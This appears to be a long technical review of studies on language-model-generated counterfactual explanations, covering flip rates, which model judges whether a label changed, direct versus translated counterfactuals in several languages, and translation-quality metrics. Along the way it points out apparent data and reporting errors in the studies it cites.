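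### Models explaining their own labels

Two studies from 2025 tested whether a language model that both classifies a text and writes the counterfactual can identify which edit would change its own answer.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven open models answer a question, revise the text so that their answer would change to a given target, and then answer the revised version. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. The six datasets covered decisions about people, income prediction, two kinds of sentiment, natural language inference and school mathematics.

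One of the mathematics problems is about a care package. Ken puts in jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally doubles the total with gummy worms. Llama 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. When it then solved its own revision, it answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.)

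On film reviews, six of the seven models reached the target in at least 84% of cases, and Llama 8B did so in 42%. In mathematics, no model exceeded 13%. On income prediction, rates ranged from 6% for Llama 8B to 100% for Gemma 27B, excluding a smaller Gemma model that almost never produced a usable revision. The researchers write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their own 18 comparisons between two sizes of model from the same family, the larger model had the higher target-flip rate in 12 and the smaller one in five.

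The result also depends on whether the model can still see the earlier conversation when it answers the revised text, so a fair check needs a new conversation. With the earlier conversation visible, Gemma 27B's rate in mathematics rose from 6% to 85%. The revised problems were the same, but the model could repeat the target answer from the conversation. The DeepSeek model's rate on film reviews fell from 92% to 54%.

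These experiments can't show whether an edit was larger than necessary, because nobody can list every possible edit of a film review. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this by describing small tables in words. A house, for example, had only a floor area, a number of bedrooms, a number of bathrooms and a number of floors, with 1,600 possible combinations. They asked each model whether every one of these houses cost more than $1.5 million. Once they had all the answers, they could look up the closest house that would have changed the model's mind, and compare it with the one the model proposed:

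excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the closest valid one. The distance d is the average change across fields, with each change measured as a fraction of that field's range, so d is 1 when every field changes by its full range.

They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on house prices, income and heart disease. One prompt only asked for a revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to measure the distance. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

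| Task | Plain prompt: valid (%) | Plain prompt: excess distance | Minimal prompt: valid (%) | Minimal prompt: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 | 0.13 | 36 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96 | 0.36 | 20 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 0.36 | 27 | 0.02 |

With the plain prompt, the models nearly always changed their answer, but by going much too far. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its proposals were the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. This tells the user almost nothing about where o3 draws the line. With the minimal prompt, most revisions stopped short of the line. The few that crossed it were close to the best possible, probably because many of those inputs were near the line to begin with. (Excess distance covers only valid counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how narrowly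 the others missed.)

Mayne and colleagues call this a trade-off between validity and minimality. It comes from the models rather than the task, because the table always contained a counterfactual that was both valid and minimal. They examined three possible causes. First, the boundary might be unstable, but when they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Second, the models might be bad at measuring distance. That could explain some of the weaker models' failures, but the reasoning models picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time and still failed at the main task.

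The third explanation fits best. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the revised text, and it often wrote about the boundary as if it belonged to another model. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

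A paragraph of text is much richer than a table of four numbers. Mayne and colleagues expect richer inputs to be harder, but that isn't certain. The effect of a word such as "dull" on a film review's label is easy to guess, while a house description gives no clue whether the model's threshold is 6,000 or 7,000 square feet.

### Who decides whether the label changed

The only way to check whether a counterfactual explanation flipped a classifier's label is to run that classifier on it. In counterfactuals written as training data, the correct label has to change. People are the natural judges of that, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model instead.

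Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compared such judges. Five generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles, film reviews and inference pairs, using two prompting methods. One was FIZLE. The other, FLARE, has the generator name the underlying features of a text before it picks out words. The judges differed in their relation to the generator:

- the generator itself
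- another model from the same family
- a model of the same size and design that had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1
- an unrelated model fine-tuned on the dataset (BERT and RoBERTa)
- an unrelated model without such fine-tuning (Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large)

Ninety native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 edits for each generator, method and dataset. For each kind of judge, the researchers counted how often its flip rate was closest to the people's and how often it was furthest away. Unrelated models without fine-tuning did best and were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest away. Fine-tuned models had a ratio of 0.54, although they were generally the most accurate classifiers on the original datasets.

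The judges' errors were large and went in both directions. When Qwen2.5-7B edited news articles with FIZLE, people found that 80% of the edits had changed the topic. The rate was 61% with Phi4 as the judge, 60% with Qwen2.5-7B judging its own edits, and 35% with BERT. For the same model's edits of film reviews, the flip rate was 62% by people's labels and between 84% and 88% by all seven judges' labels. The best kind of judge was off by an average of 23 percentage points. (The study describes its differences as judge minus people, but they make sense only as people minus judge, because some judges' flip rates would otherwise be above 100%.)

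For training data, BERT's 35% is a serious undercount, but for an explanation of BERT it would be the correct figure.

The case for choosing an unrelated model without fine-tuning is weaker than the ratio suggests. Mistral-Large is such a model, yet on the inference pairs edited with FLARE it was further from the human result than any other judge, for all five generators. The human result there is also doubtful, because people reportedly found that every sampled inference edit had changed the label, for every generator and both methods, although their overall agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55).

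The judge's accuracy also depends on how the question is asked. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 counterfactuals written by people, some with a wrong label attached, and asked whether the text fitted the label. On inference pairs, it accepted about 40% of the wrong labels. GPT-3.5 did worse, and both models improved when they had to choose a label without seeing a proposed one. GPT-4 also favoured counterfactuals that it had written, so using a model to judge its own counterfactuals is risky unless the aim is to explain that model's own labels.

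### Results from 2026

Kalyvas and colleagues repeated the self-explanation test in September 2026, but with models from 2024. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and a two-label version of natural language inference. Averaged over three prompts, the flip rate on reviews rose from 4% for the smallest Llama to 89% for the largest, and the flip rate on inference rose from 51% for the smallest Qwen to 94% for the largest. Larger models also made a larger share of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label, but even the largest models made only about half of their changes there.

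(The inference example they print has the two texts the wrong way round. It treats "An animal is running outside" as proof that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. If the real prompts did the same, those flip rates still show whether a model can change its own answer, but not on the intended task.)

The trade-off between validity and minimality also appears here. Listing the important words first usually led to smaller edits. For the three largest Qwen models, it also lowered the flip rate on both tasks. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on film reviews, for example, fell from 94% to 83%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this step makes explanations look better without making them more faithful. Their figures are more mixed, since the step raised the flip rate over the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

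*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that flip rates did not rise consistently with size among uncompressed models. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters changed their own label on 65%, 67% and 64% of inference pairs, and on 35%, 38% and 31% of news articles. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had also reported that more parameters alone did not bring the hoped-for improvement. The 2026 study mainly examined quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. It found that quantization usually did only moderate harm to self-explanations, and that larger models kept more of their faithfulness.

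The prompt may explain much of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues used FIZLE, which has the model list the important words first. When Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model list these words first, increasing Qwen's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised its flip rate on film reviews only from 81% to 82%. With their plain prompt, the rate rose from 65% to 92%. Larger models may be better at finding an edit that flips the prediction, but listing the words in advance can keep them from making that edit.

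News topics are still difficult for newer generators. Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, is the most recent generator in the iFlip experiments. With a single direct prompt, it flipped BERT's label on only 16% of news articles, compared with 68% of film reviews. None of these studies tests a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models can predict their own answers better than those that Mayne and colleagues tested.

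Flip rates vary widely between papers, even for the same model. Three of the studies above had Qwen2.5-32B edit AG News articles with FIZLE and then judge its own edits. The flip rate was 31% in the quantization study, 49% in *FitCF* and about 73% in *Truth or Twist?*. Part of the gap may arise because *Truth or Twist?* compares the new label with the dataset's label, so an article that Qwen would have misclassified anyway can count as a flip. The rest may come from differences in the sampled articles or the wording of the prompts. The 42-point gap is larger than most of the improvements the papers report, so flip rates are useful mainly for comparisons within the same experiment.

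## Experiments in several languages: direct against translated counterfactuals

Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare, so the best evidence on translation comes from two studies that each tested both direct and translated counterfactuals. In both studies, the translated ones changed the classifier's label more often in most comparisons. Only one study also counted how often the new label was the requested one, and translation usually lowered that rate.

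### Three generators explaining mBERT

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tested both routes with its three generators on XNLI and SIB200. The instructions were always in English, the language in which the researchers expected the models to be strongest. On the translated route, each generator translated its own English edit, with instructions to be accurate and natural and to preserve the tone, style and cultural nuances.

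The reported percentages for SIB200 correspond to 204 sentences, so one sentence changes a percentage by about half a point. Those for XNLI correspond to about 2,500 pairs, so chance affects them much less. The generators could change only the premise of each pair.

The XNLI prompt, as printed, contradicts itself. It names a target relation for each pair, but one sentence of the request always asks for a neutral relation. A generator that was supposed to produce a contradiction therefore got two different instructions. This may be one reason why the flip rates on XNLI were only about half those on SIB200, though the researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task. The any-flip rates for three of the languages were:

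| Generator | Language | XNLI, direct (%) | XNLI, translated (%) | SIB200, direct (%) | SIB200, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | German | 46.6 | 44.5 | 77.5 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Spanish | 49.4 | 46.0 | 72.5 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 38.3 | 43.7 | 84.8 | 92.6 |
| Gemma3-27B | German | 38.2 | 42.5 | 79.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | Spanish | 39.9 | 42.7 | 80.9 | 89.2 |
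| Gemma3-27B | Swahili | 33.9 | 43.0 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | German | 42.2 | 47.6 | 78.4 | 86.3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Spanish | 44.7 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama3.3-70B | Swahili | 34.4 | 44.8 | 91.2 | 85.3 |

Translation raised the any-flip rate in 22 of 30 comparisons, which covered three generators, five languages besides English and two tasks. The average gain was 4 percentage points on both tasks, but it varied widely by generator. For Qwen, the smallest, translation made almost no difference on XNLI and raised the rate by 9 points on SIB200. For Llama, the largest, it raised the rate by 6.5 points on XNLI and lowered it by 2.4 points on SIB200.

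The researchers conclude that the gains come mainly from the quality of the English edits. The XNLI results fit this explanation well. Gemma's direct edits flipped between 34% and 40% of the labels, depending on the language. Its translated edits flipped between 42.4% and 43.0% in all five languages, just below the 43.4% it reached in English. The English edits seem to have kept most of their effect in translation, even in Swahili, where Gemma's direct edits did worst.

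These rates also include any flips caused by translation itself, and the study has no translation-only control. mBERT's accuracy on XNLI ranges from 52% to 75% across the five languages, so it would be something of a coincidence if such flips brought them all to almost the same total, but the rates alone can't rule that out.

On SIB200 the translated rates follow the English ones less closely. They were higher than the English rate in six of 15 cases, though never by more than five sentences. Llama's Spanish rate stands out because it fell by 10 points after translation, and the researchers give no specific reason for the drop.

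### Similarity scores and an encoder without Swahili

Translation lowered the embedding similarity between counterfactual and original in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The average fall was about 0.10 in Arabic, German, Spanish and Hindi, and 0.55 in Swahili, which accounts for more than half of the total fall.

Both studies compute similarity with the same small embedding model, paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2. *Pretrained Models*, in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the software library that provides the model, lists the 50-odd languages used to train the library's multilingual models. The list includes every language in the two studies except Swahili. The model may still have learned some Swahili in earlier training, but the later training meant to bring sentences with the same meaning close together did not cover it.

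Such a model can still detect that two Swahili texts share most of their words, and it may mostly be measuring that overlap. The scores in *MACRO* suggest this. Among Qwen3-8B's direct edits of SIB200 sentences, the Swahili ones had the highest average similarity to their originals of all seven languages (0.84), but also the largest average edit distance (0.32). Differences between scripts can't explain this, because English, German and Vietnamese also use the Latin alphabet. A few very long outputs could explain it, by raising the average distance while most edits stayed small.

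This weakens one claim in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*. Direct Swahili edits had the highest similarity there too, and the researchers inferred that the generators had changed less in Swahili. They may be right, but showing it would require a measure other than this encoder.

It is also unclear which original they compared the translations with. Gemma3-27B's Swahili translations, which native speakers rated highly, scored only 0.26 on SIB200. In *MACRO*, Qwen3-8B's Swahili translations scored 0.52 with the same encoder, although the one that the researchers print for SIB200 is gibberish. Better translations shouldn't score half as much. The difference would make sense if *MACRO* compared Swahili with Swahili, while the earlier study compared the translations with the English originals, which this encoder can hardly relate to Swahili text.

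The printed formula refers only to "the original input", which allows either reading. If the researchers also took mBERT's original labels from the English texts, the translated any-flip rates would include every case where mBERT simply labels a text differently in two languages.

The effect of translation on fluency varied by dataset. On XNLI, translated counterfactuals had higher perplexity than direct ones in 13 of 15 comparisons, but on SIB200 they had lower perplexity in 11 of 15. The researchers report an average fluency loss of 38%, which hides the improvement on SIB200.

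### The Arabic sentences in SIB200

The study's Arabic results on SIB200 add to the suspicion that it used Acehnese sentences by mistake. In the English version of the printed example with the unusual letters, Vidal is a 28-year-old footballer who had joined Barça from Sevilla three seasons earlier. The word for "years" in the supposed Arabic version is unlike anything in Arabic but close to "tahun" in Malay, which is related to Acehnese.

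The task was to change the topic from sports to travel. The generator's edit, in real Arabic, says that Vidal travelled from Dubai to Europe last summer for 28 days. In the other five languages, the edits kept his age and said that he travelled from Seville to Barcelona. The researchers treat Dubai as a sign of geographic bias. A simpler explanation is that the generator failed to parse the sentence and filled in likely words.

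The averages for the Arabic SIB200 file are also unusual. On XNLI, direct Arabic edits look like those in other languages, with similarities between 0.84 and 0.89 and perplexities between 36 and 38. On SIB200, Arabic has the lowest similarity of the six languages for every generator, and its perplexity is between 77 and 124, while no other language exceeds 54. In *MACRO*, where the printed SIB200 example is in standard Arabic, Arabic does not stand out in this way, and the paper's four models classify between 80% and 88% of the Arabic sentences correctly.

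This evidence is circumstantial. Until someone matches the printed sentence to the Acehnese file that Adelani and colleagues published, it is safer to leave these results out of the comparison between direct and translated counterfactuals. Leaving them out changes little, since translation raises the any-flip rate in 20 of the 27 remaining comparisons.

### Models that explain their own labels

In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues generated both direct and translated counterfactuals with Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-12B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The languages were English, German, Chinese, Arabic, Vietnamese, Swahili and Russian. The researchers picked each target label at random, excluding the correct label and the one the model had predicted.

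Their prompts put less emphasis on making small edits. For SIB200, they kept the example with the athlete and the patient but dropped the instruction not to make unnecessary changes. For TAXI1500, the worked example replaced "Trust in God and do not be afraid" with a new sentence, "Be kind to others and forgive those who wrong you", rather than editing it.

Four models, six languages and two datasets give 48 comparisons. Translation raised the any-flip rate in 33 of them and lowered the target-flip rate in at least 38. In at least 25, both happened at once. Averaged over the six languages, the results for three of the models were:

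| Model | Dataset | Any-flip rate, direct (%) | Any-flip rate, translated (%) | Target-flip rate, direct (%) | Target-flip rate, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | SIB200 | 62 | 69 | 54 | 38 |
| Gemma3-12B | SIB200 | 81 | 80 | 74 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | SIB200 | 62 | 63 | 51 | 42 |
| Gemma3-4B | TAXI1500 | 53 | 88 | 38 | 31 |
| Gemma3-12B | TAXI1500 | 74 | 88 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | TAXI1500 | 49 | 46 | 30 | 26 |

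Wang and colleagues write that translated counterfactuals have a higher any-flip rate than direct ones. In these averages, the difference is clear only for the Gemma models on TAXI1500 and, to a lesser extent, for Gemma3-4B on SIB200. For the two Qwen models together, the rate was higher after translation in 13 of 24 comparisons, about what chance would give.

The any-flip rate can rise while the target-flip rate falls, as Gemma3-4B's results on Chinese Bible verses show. Its direct edits changed the label for 52% of the verses and reached the target label for 41%, so about four in five flips reached the target. With translation, the any-flip rate rose to 89% but the target-flip rate fell to 32%, so only about one flip in three reached the target. Picking the new label at random from the other five would reach the target one time in five.

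The English results help locate the cause, because the translated counterfactuals start as English edits. In English, Gemma3-4B changed 53% of its labels and reached the target for 43% of the verses. After translation, the any-flip rate rose to 84–92%, depending on the language, while the target-flip rate fell to 27–35%. A faithful translation preserves an edit and can't make it more effective. Labels in the other languages weren't generally easier to flip either, since direct edits changed only 50–57% of them. So most of the additional flips were probably unrelated to the requested change.

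Such flips could be systematic. If something in the translated texts made the model label nearly all of them "description", most labels would change, and some would match the target by accident. Telling this apart from random errors requires knowing which labels the model assigned, and the published totals don't show that.

The one clear exception to the overall pattern is Gemma3-12B with Swahili verses, where translation raised the any-flip rate from 69% to 92% and the target-flip rate from 58% to 77%.

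Single comparisons are weak evidence, however. The translated rates all correspond to samples of 99 sentences for SIB200 and 111 verses for TAXI1500, and with so few texts a rate can easily be ten points off by chance. Many of the direct rates don't fit these sample sizes, so they probably come from a larger sample or from several runs. The paper contains two different any-flip rates, 62% and 71%, for Qwen3-4B's direct edits of German SIB200 sentences. The fall in target-flip rates is more convincing because it recurs across models, languages and both datasets.

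These results also make the earlier study harder to interpret, because it reported only any-flip rates. Translation raised Qwen2.5-7B's rates on SIB200 by 16 points in German and 20 in Spanish. Those extra flips may have changed the label to the requested topic or to any of the other five.

### Translations many times longer than the text

Every increase in the any-flip rate of more than 20 points came from a Gemma model on TAXI1500. The Gemma models' translations were abnormally long there, as they were on SIB200. Gemma3-4B's average normalised edit distance on TAXI1500 was 8.0 in German and 26.7 in Chinese, so its outputs must have averaged at least seven times the length of the German verses and 25 times that of the Chinese ones. Gemma3-12B's distances were almost the same. The Qwen models' averages never exceeded 1.9.

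Chinese needs far fewer characters than German to say the same thing, so the same amount of added text produces a much larger ratio. The distances are consistent with the Gemma models adding a similar amount of text to translations in every language.

The translation prompt printed in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* allows the generator to add comments to its translation. The editing prompts require the generator to put its result between two markers, so that a program can remove everything else. The translation prompt has no markers and no instruction to return only the translation. If Wang and colleagues reused it for *MACRO*, any comments would have stayed in the counterfactual, and the model would have classified them along with the verse. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* shows no sign of this problem, since Gemma3-27B's translations were about as similar to the originals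 as Llama's.

Perplexity scores support the idea that the translated counterfactuals contain added text. For Gemma3-4B's German verses, perplexity was 34 for direct edits and 12 for translated ones. Several versions of the same verse in one output would lower perplexity, because the second version is much easier for a language model to predict than the first.

Wang and colleagues cite printed examples to support their explanation, translation artifacts. All the examples come from Qwen3-8B, and none is close to seven times the length of its original, so they can't show what the Gemma models added.

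Unlike the Swahili sentences in SIB200, the Swahili Bible verses in TAXI1500 weren't translated from the English ones beside them. Bible translations also often use older language. A machine translation of even an unedited English verse may therefore differ a lot from the Swahili verse it replaces. This difference is unlikely to be the main cause of the Gemma models' extra flips, because the Qwen models translated verses from the same Bibles and their any-flip rates hardly changed on average.

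### One English edit in six languages

The examples from Qwen3-8B do show how little a translated edit can control the label. One SIB200 sentence is about the early detection of cancer, tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in patients in low-income countries. The target was evidently "travel", and Qwen changed only "patients" to "travelers". In English, this moved the label from science/technology to health. Qwen then translated the edited sentence into the other languages and labelled the results:

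| Language | Label of the original | Label of the translated counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | health | travel |
| Chinese | health | science/technology |
| German | science/technology | science/technology |
| Russian | health | health |
| Swahili | health | travel |
| Vietnamese | health | health |

The Chinese translation is accurate and mentions travellers, but its label changed to science/technology. The translation counts as a success for the any-flip rate and a failure for the target-flip rate.

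The Swahili edit reached its target, but the text makes no sense. Even the target-flip rate can't detect this kind of failure, so both rates count the edit as a success. The text begins with "Wanaresearcher", a Swahili prefix attached to the English word "researcher". After a few more words, it repeats a phrase about travelling until it breaks off. The diseases, countries and survival rates are all gone. Qwen labelled the text "travel", presumably because the Swahili verb for travelling is one of the few content words left.

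The translated route has a further problem when the original label differs between languages, and even a perfect translation wouldn't fix it. Qwen labelled the English version of the sentence science/technology, so it wrote the English edit to move the sentence away from that label. It labelled the Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Swahili and Vietnamese versions health. In the terms that Ross and her co-authors used, the English edit answers "why science/technology and not travel?", while the reader of the Arabic explanation wants to know "why health and not travel?"

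In a contrasting example, a Bible verse says that a servant of the Lord should not fight but be gentle, and Qwen's English edit only added "and avoiding anger and pride". The label stayed at "grace" in English and in five of the six translations, but changed to "recommendation" in Arabic. Since the edit did not change the English label, the Arabic wording is a likely cause, but only a translation of the unedited verse could show whether the added words mattered.

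### Translations compared with the wrong sentences

On SIB200, translated counterfactuals in Arabic and Chinese have an average similarity to their originals of only 0.06 to 0.08 for all four models. Added text might explain the low scores for the Gemma models, but Qwen3-8B's translations are of fairly normal length. Its German, Vietnamese and Russian translations have a similarity of about 0.66, and on TAXI1500 its Arabic and Chinese translations score 0.60 and 0.64. The printed Chinese translation repeats nearly everything in its original, so its similarity can't be close to zero.

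The researchers' program most likely compared each Arabic or Chinese translation with the original of a different sentence, which could happen if two files list the sentences in different orders. This would also distort the flip rates. Based on Adelani and colleagues' topic counts, two randomly chosen SIB200 sentences have different topics about 83% of the time, so mismatched sentences would produce many flips whatever the edits did. The Qwen models' any-flip rates for translated counterfactuals are consistent with this, at 72% to 77% in Arabic and Chinese and only 47% to 60% in German, Vietnamese and Russian.

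Nobody has confirmed the mix-up, but the main pattern holds without the eight comparisons it would affect. Translation raised the any-flip rate in 27 of the other 40 comparisons and lowered the target-flip rate in at least 30.

### Whether English is the best language to edit in

Translating counterfactuals from English makes sense only if models write better ones in English, and the two studies disagree on whether they do. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* concludes that direct counterfactuals in English tend to have the highest any-flip rates, and that English, German and Spanish generally do better than Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues say their results contradict this, and argue that the best language depends on the model and on where its decision boundaries lie in each language.

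The first study's results only partly support its conclusion. English had the highest any-flip rate in three of the six combinations of generator and task, and tied with Arabic for the highest in a fourth. On XNLI, English, German and Spanish had higher rates than the other three languages with every generator. On SIB200, however, German and Spanish had the two lowest rates with every generator, and Swahili had the highest rate with Llama.

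The two studies' results on SIB200, the only dataset both used, differ less than they seem to. Neither study finds a general advantage for European languages there. In *MACRO*, English had the highest any-flip rate in only one of eight combinations of model and dataset (Gemma3-12B on TAXI1500). *MACRO* doesn't include natural language inference, so it can't contradict the XNLI results, which are the strongest evidence for an advantage in English. The studies also explain different models, and mBERT is much more accurate in English than in Swahili.

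Which language comes first also depends on the measure. By target-flip rate, English came first in three of *MACRO*'s eight combinations, all on TAXI1500. Its largest lead was with Qwen3-4B, which reached 49% in English and at most 36% in any other language. On SIB200, English never came first by either measure. Chinese did best for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and Vietnamese for Qwen3-8B.

Wang and colleagues also describe the differences between languages with a lot of training data and those with little as surprisingly small. That holds for most of their any-flip rates. But on SIB200, Qwen3-8B reached the requested topic for only 24% of the Swahili sentences, compared with 49% to 61% in the other languages. The Gemma models showed no such gap. Gemma3-12B reached the requested topic for 73% of the Swahili sentences and 76% of the English ones.

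Editing in English did not help Qwen3-8B in Swahili, where its target-flip rate was 24% for both direct and translated counterfactuals. With the translated route, a model that is weak in Swahili doesn't have to edit in it, but it still has to write the Swahili translation and then classify it.

Larger models didn't reliably narrow the gap between languages either. In the XNLI experiments, the gap between direct edits in English and in Swahili was 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 9 for Gemma3-27B and 16 for Llama3.3-70B. Llama had the highest English rate of the three, but its Swahili rate was 4 points lower than Qwen's, even though Qwen is a tenth of its size. The three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason for these differences. All seven generators in the two studies are open models from 2024 and 2025, and their results may not hold for the much stronger models of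 late 2026.

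## Measurements of translation quality set against flip rates

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports almost no relationship between translation quality and gains in flip rate for translated counterfactuals, and concludes that translation quality contributes little. But in one case, translations that native speakers found nearly meaningless flipped as many labels as the English edits they were translated from. The any-flip rate may therefore be a poor way to detect bad translations.

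### Three scores that need a reference

Automatic scores usually compare a machine's translation with a reference, which is an existing good translation of the same sentence. The study uses three automatic scores.

BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words in the output that also occur in the reference. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that match, then

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

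where b is a penalty for outputs that are shorter than the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference is "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation" and the output is "The patient improved during rehabilitation". Three of the output's five words match, and one of its four word pairs, but no sequence of three words. BLEU is therefore zero, although the two sentences mean nearly the same. Averaged over many sentences, the score is less erratic.

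chrF compares sequences of characters instead, usually up to six at a time. P is the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. In its common form,

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

which gives more weight to R. The study reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. "Improved" earns partial credit here because it shares seven letters with "improvement".

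XCOMET is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It gives an overall score, from 0 to 1 in the study, and marks which stretches of text contain errors and how severe they are. Unlike the other two, it can recognise a good paraphrase.

### Why a round trip mixes two translations

Newly written counterfactuals have no references, so the researchers scored back-translations instead. If e′ is the English counterfactual, T the translation out of English and B the translation back, then

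round-trip score = score of B(T(e′)) against e′

A low score can mean that T produced bad Swahili, or that T produced good Swahili and B mistranslated it. BLEU falls even when both translations are good, because they may use different synonyms. Llama3.3-70B's Arabic translations of SIB200 counterfactuals have a BLEU of only 0.18, but native speakers rated them 98.5 out of 100.

Errors can also cancel out on the way back. A language model may produce a sensible English sentence from broken Swahili, and any English word that T failed to translate comes back intact. A translator that returned the English text unchanged would even get a perfect round-trip score. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found that several systems copied large portions of the source text. Comparing a translation directly with its source can catch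 this copying. On one such metric they tested, pure copies scored 0.23 and human translations 0.55.

The round trip does detect complete failure. Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili has a BLEU of 0.04 on both datasets, and the next lowest score in the study is 0.11.

None of the scores measures whether the edit survived translation, which matters most for a counterfactual. If a twenty-word sentence loses only the word that the generator changed, the other nineteen still match and the score stays high. Metrics also differ in how they react to such small changes. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems against clean references and again against references with deliberate errors. Swapping names in the references reversed the order of 8 of the 36 pairs of systems under chrF, but only 2 or 3 under XCOMET. References in the wrong language hardly changed chrF's ranking but shifted those of the learned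 metrics.

### What the native speakers rated

The researchers also recruited ten native speakers, two for each language other than English. For each generator and dataset, both speakers rated the same ten texts from 0 ("No meaning preserved") to 100. Their average ratings were:

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, XNLI | Qwen2.5-7B, SIB200 | Gemma3-27B, XNLI | Gemma3-27B, SIB200 | Llama3.3-70B, XNLI | Llama3.3-70B, SIB200 |
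|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 60.00 | 95.00 | 88.00 | 98.25 | 70.25 | 98.50 |
| German | 84.50 | 88.25 | 80.50 | 92.50 | 90.00 | 97.88 |
| Spanish | 87.50 | 91.10 | 77.00 | 90.55 | 88.50 | 99.40 |
| Hindi | 23.60 | 71.00 | 84.50 | 90.50 | 87.20 | 84.05 |
| Swahili | 11.23 | 7.88 | 83.50 | 89.60 | 79.53 | 86.68 |

It isn't entirely clear which texts the annotators rated. According to the guideline, they would see an English original and its translation into their own language, but it later instructs them to judge how well the "system-generated English translation" conveys the meaning of the sentence in their language, and not to penalise awkward English. The results caption describes the texts as back-translated, but the symbol next to that word stands for the translation out of English.

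The annotators probably rated translations in the target language, as the method description states. The researchers took their rating procedure from a study of Manchu, an endangered language. Their guideline still thanks annotators for helping improve translation for "endangered languages", although none of the five languages is endangered. Its lines about English output may also be left over from the Manchu study. If the annotators did rate back-translations, the low Swahili scores could partly reflect poor translation of Qwen's Swahili into English.

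Small differences in the ratings mean little, since each average covers only ten texts. Different people rated each language, so a German 80 and a Swahili 84 may not represent the same quality. The ratings from each language's two annotators correlated at 0.90 for Swahili and 0.51 for German. Raters agree more easily when some translations are nearly useless and others are good, so the higher Swahili correlation doesn't necessarily mean that those raters were more careful.

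### Fifteen chrF scores that look like flip rates

The researchers compared the automatic scores with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. On XNLI, all three scores agreed reasonably well with the annotators, with correlations of 0.60 for BLEU, 0.77 for chrF and 0.52 for XCOMET. On SIB200, the correlations were 0.49 for BLEU and 0.46 for XCOMET, but −0.48 for chrF. So chrF, which agreed best with the annotators on XNLI, seemed to rate worse translations higher on SIB200. The researchers don't explain this result.

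The most likely explanation is that the SIB200 column doesn't contain chrF scores. For Qwen in Swahili, chrF is 27 on XNLI and 89 on SIB200, but BLEU is 0.04 on both. A chrF of 89 would mean the back-translations were almost identical to the English counterfactuals, which is impossible if the two share hardly any word sequences, as the BLEU score indicates.

The numbers also follow a pattern that chrF has no reason to produce. The SIB200 test set has 204 sentences, as Adelani and colleagues report, and every one of the 15 values is a whole number of sentences divided by 204:

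| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-27B | Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 91.18 (186/204) | 79.41 (162/204) | 86.27 (176/204) |
| German | 90.20 (184/204) | 79.90 (163/204) | 87.25 (178/204) |
| Spanish | 87.75 (179/204) | 82.35 (168/204) | 84.31 (172/204) |
| Hindi | 90.20 (184/204) | 81.37 (166/204) | 87.75 (179/204) |
| Swahili | 89.22 (182/204) | 83.82 (171/204) | 91.67 (187/204) |

Only about one in 49 numbers with two decimals is a multiple of 1/204 in this sense. The chance that 15 unrelated scores would all be multiples is less than one in a trillion trillion, so somebody must have calculated these scores by counting sentences and dividing by 204.

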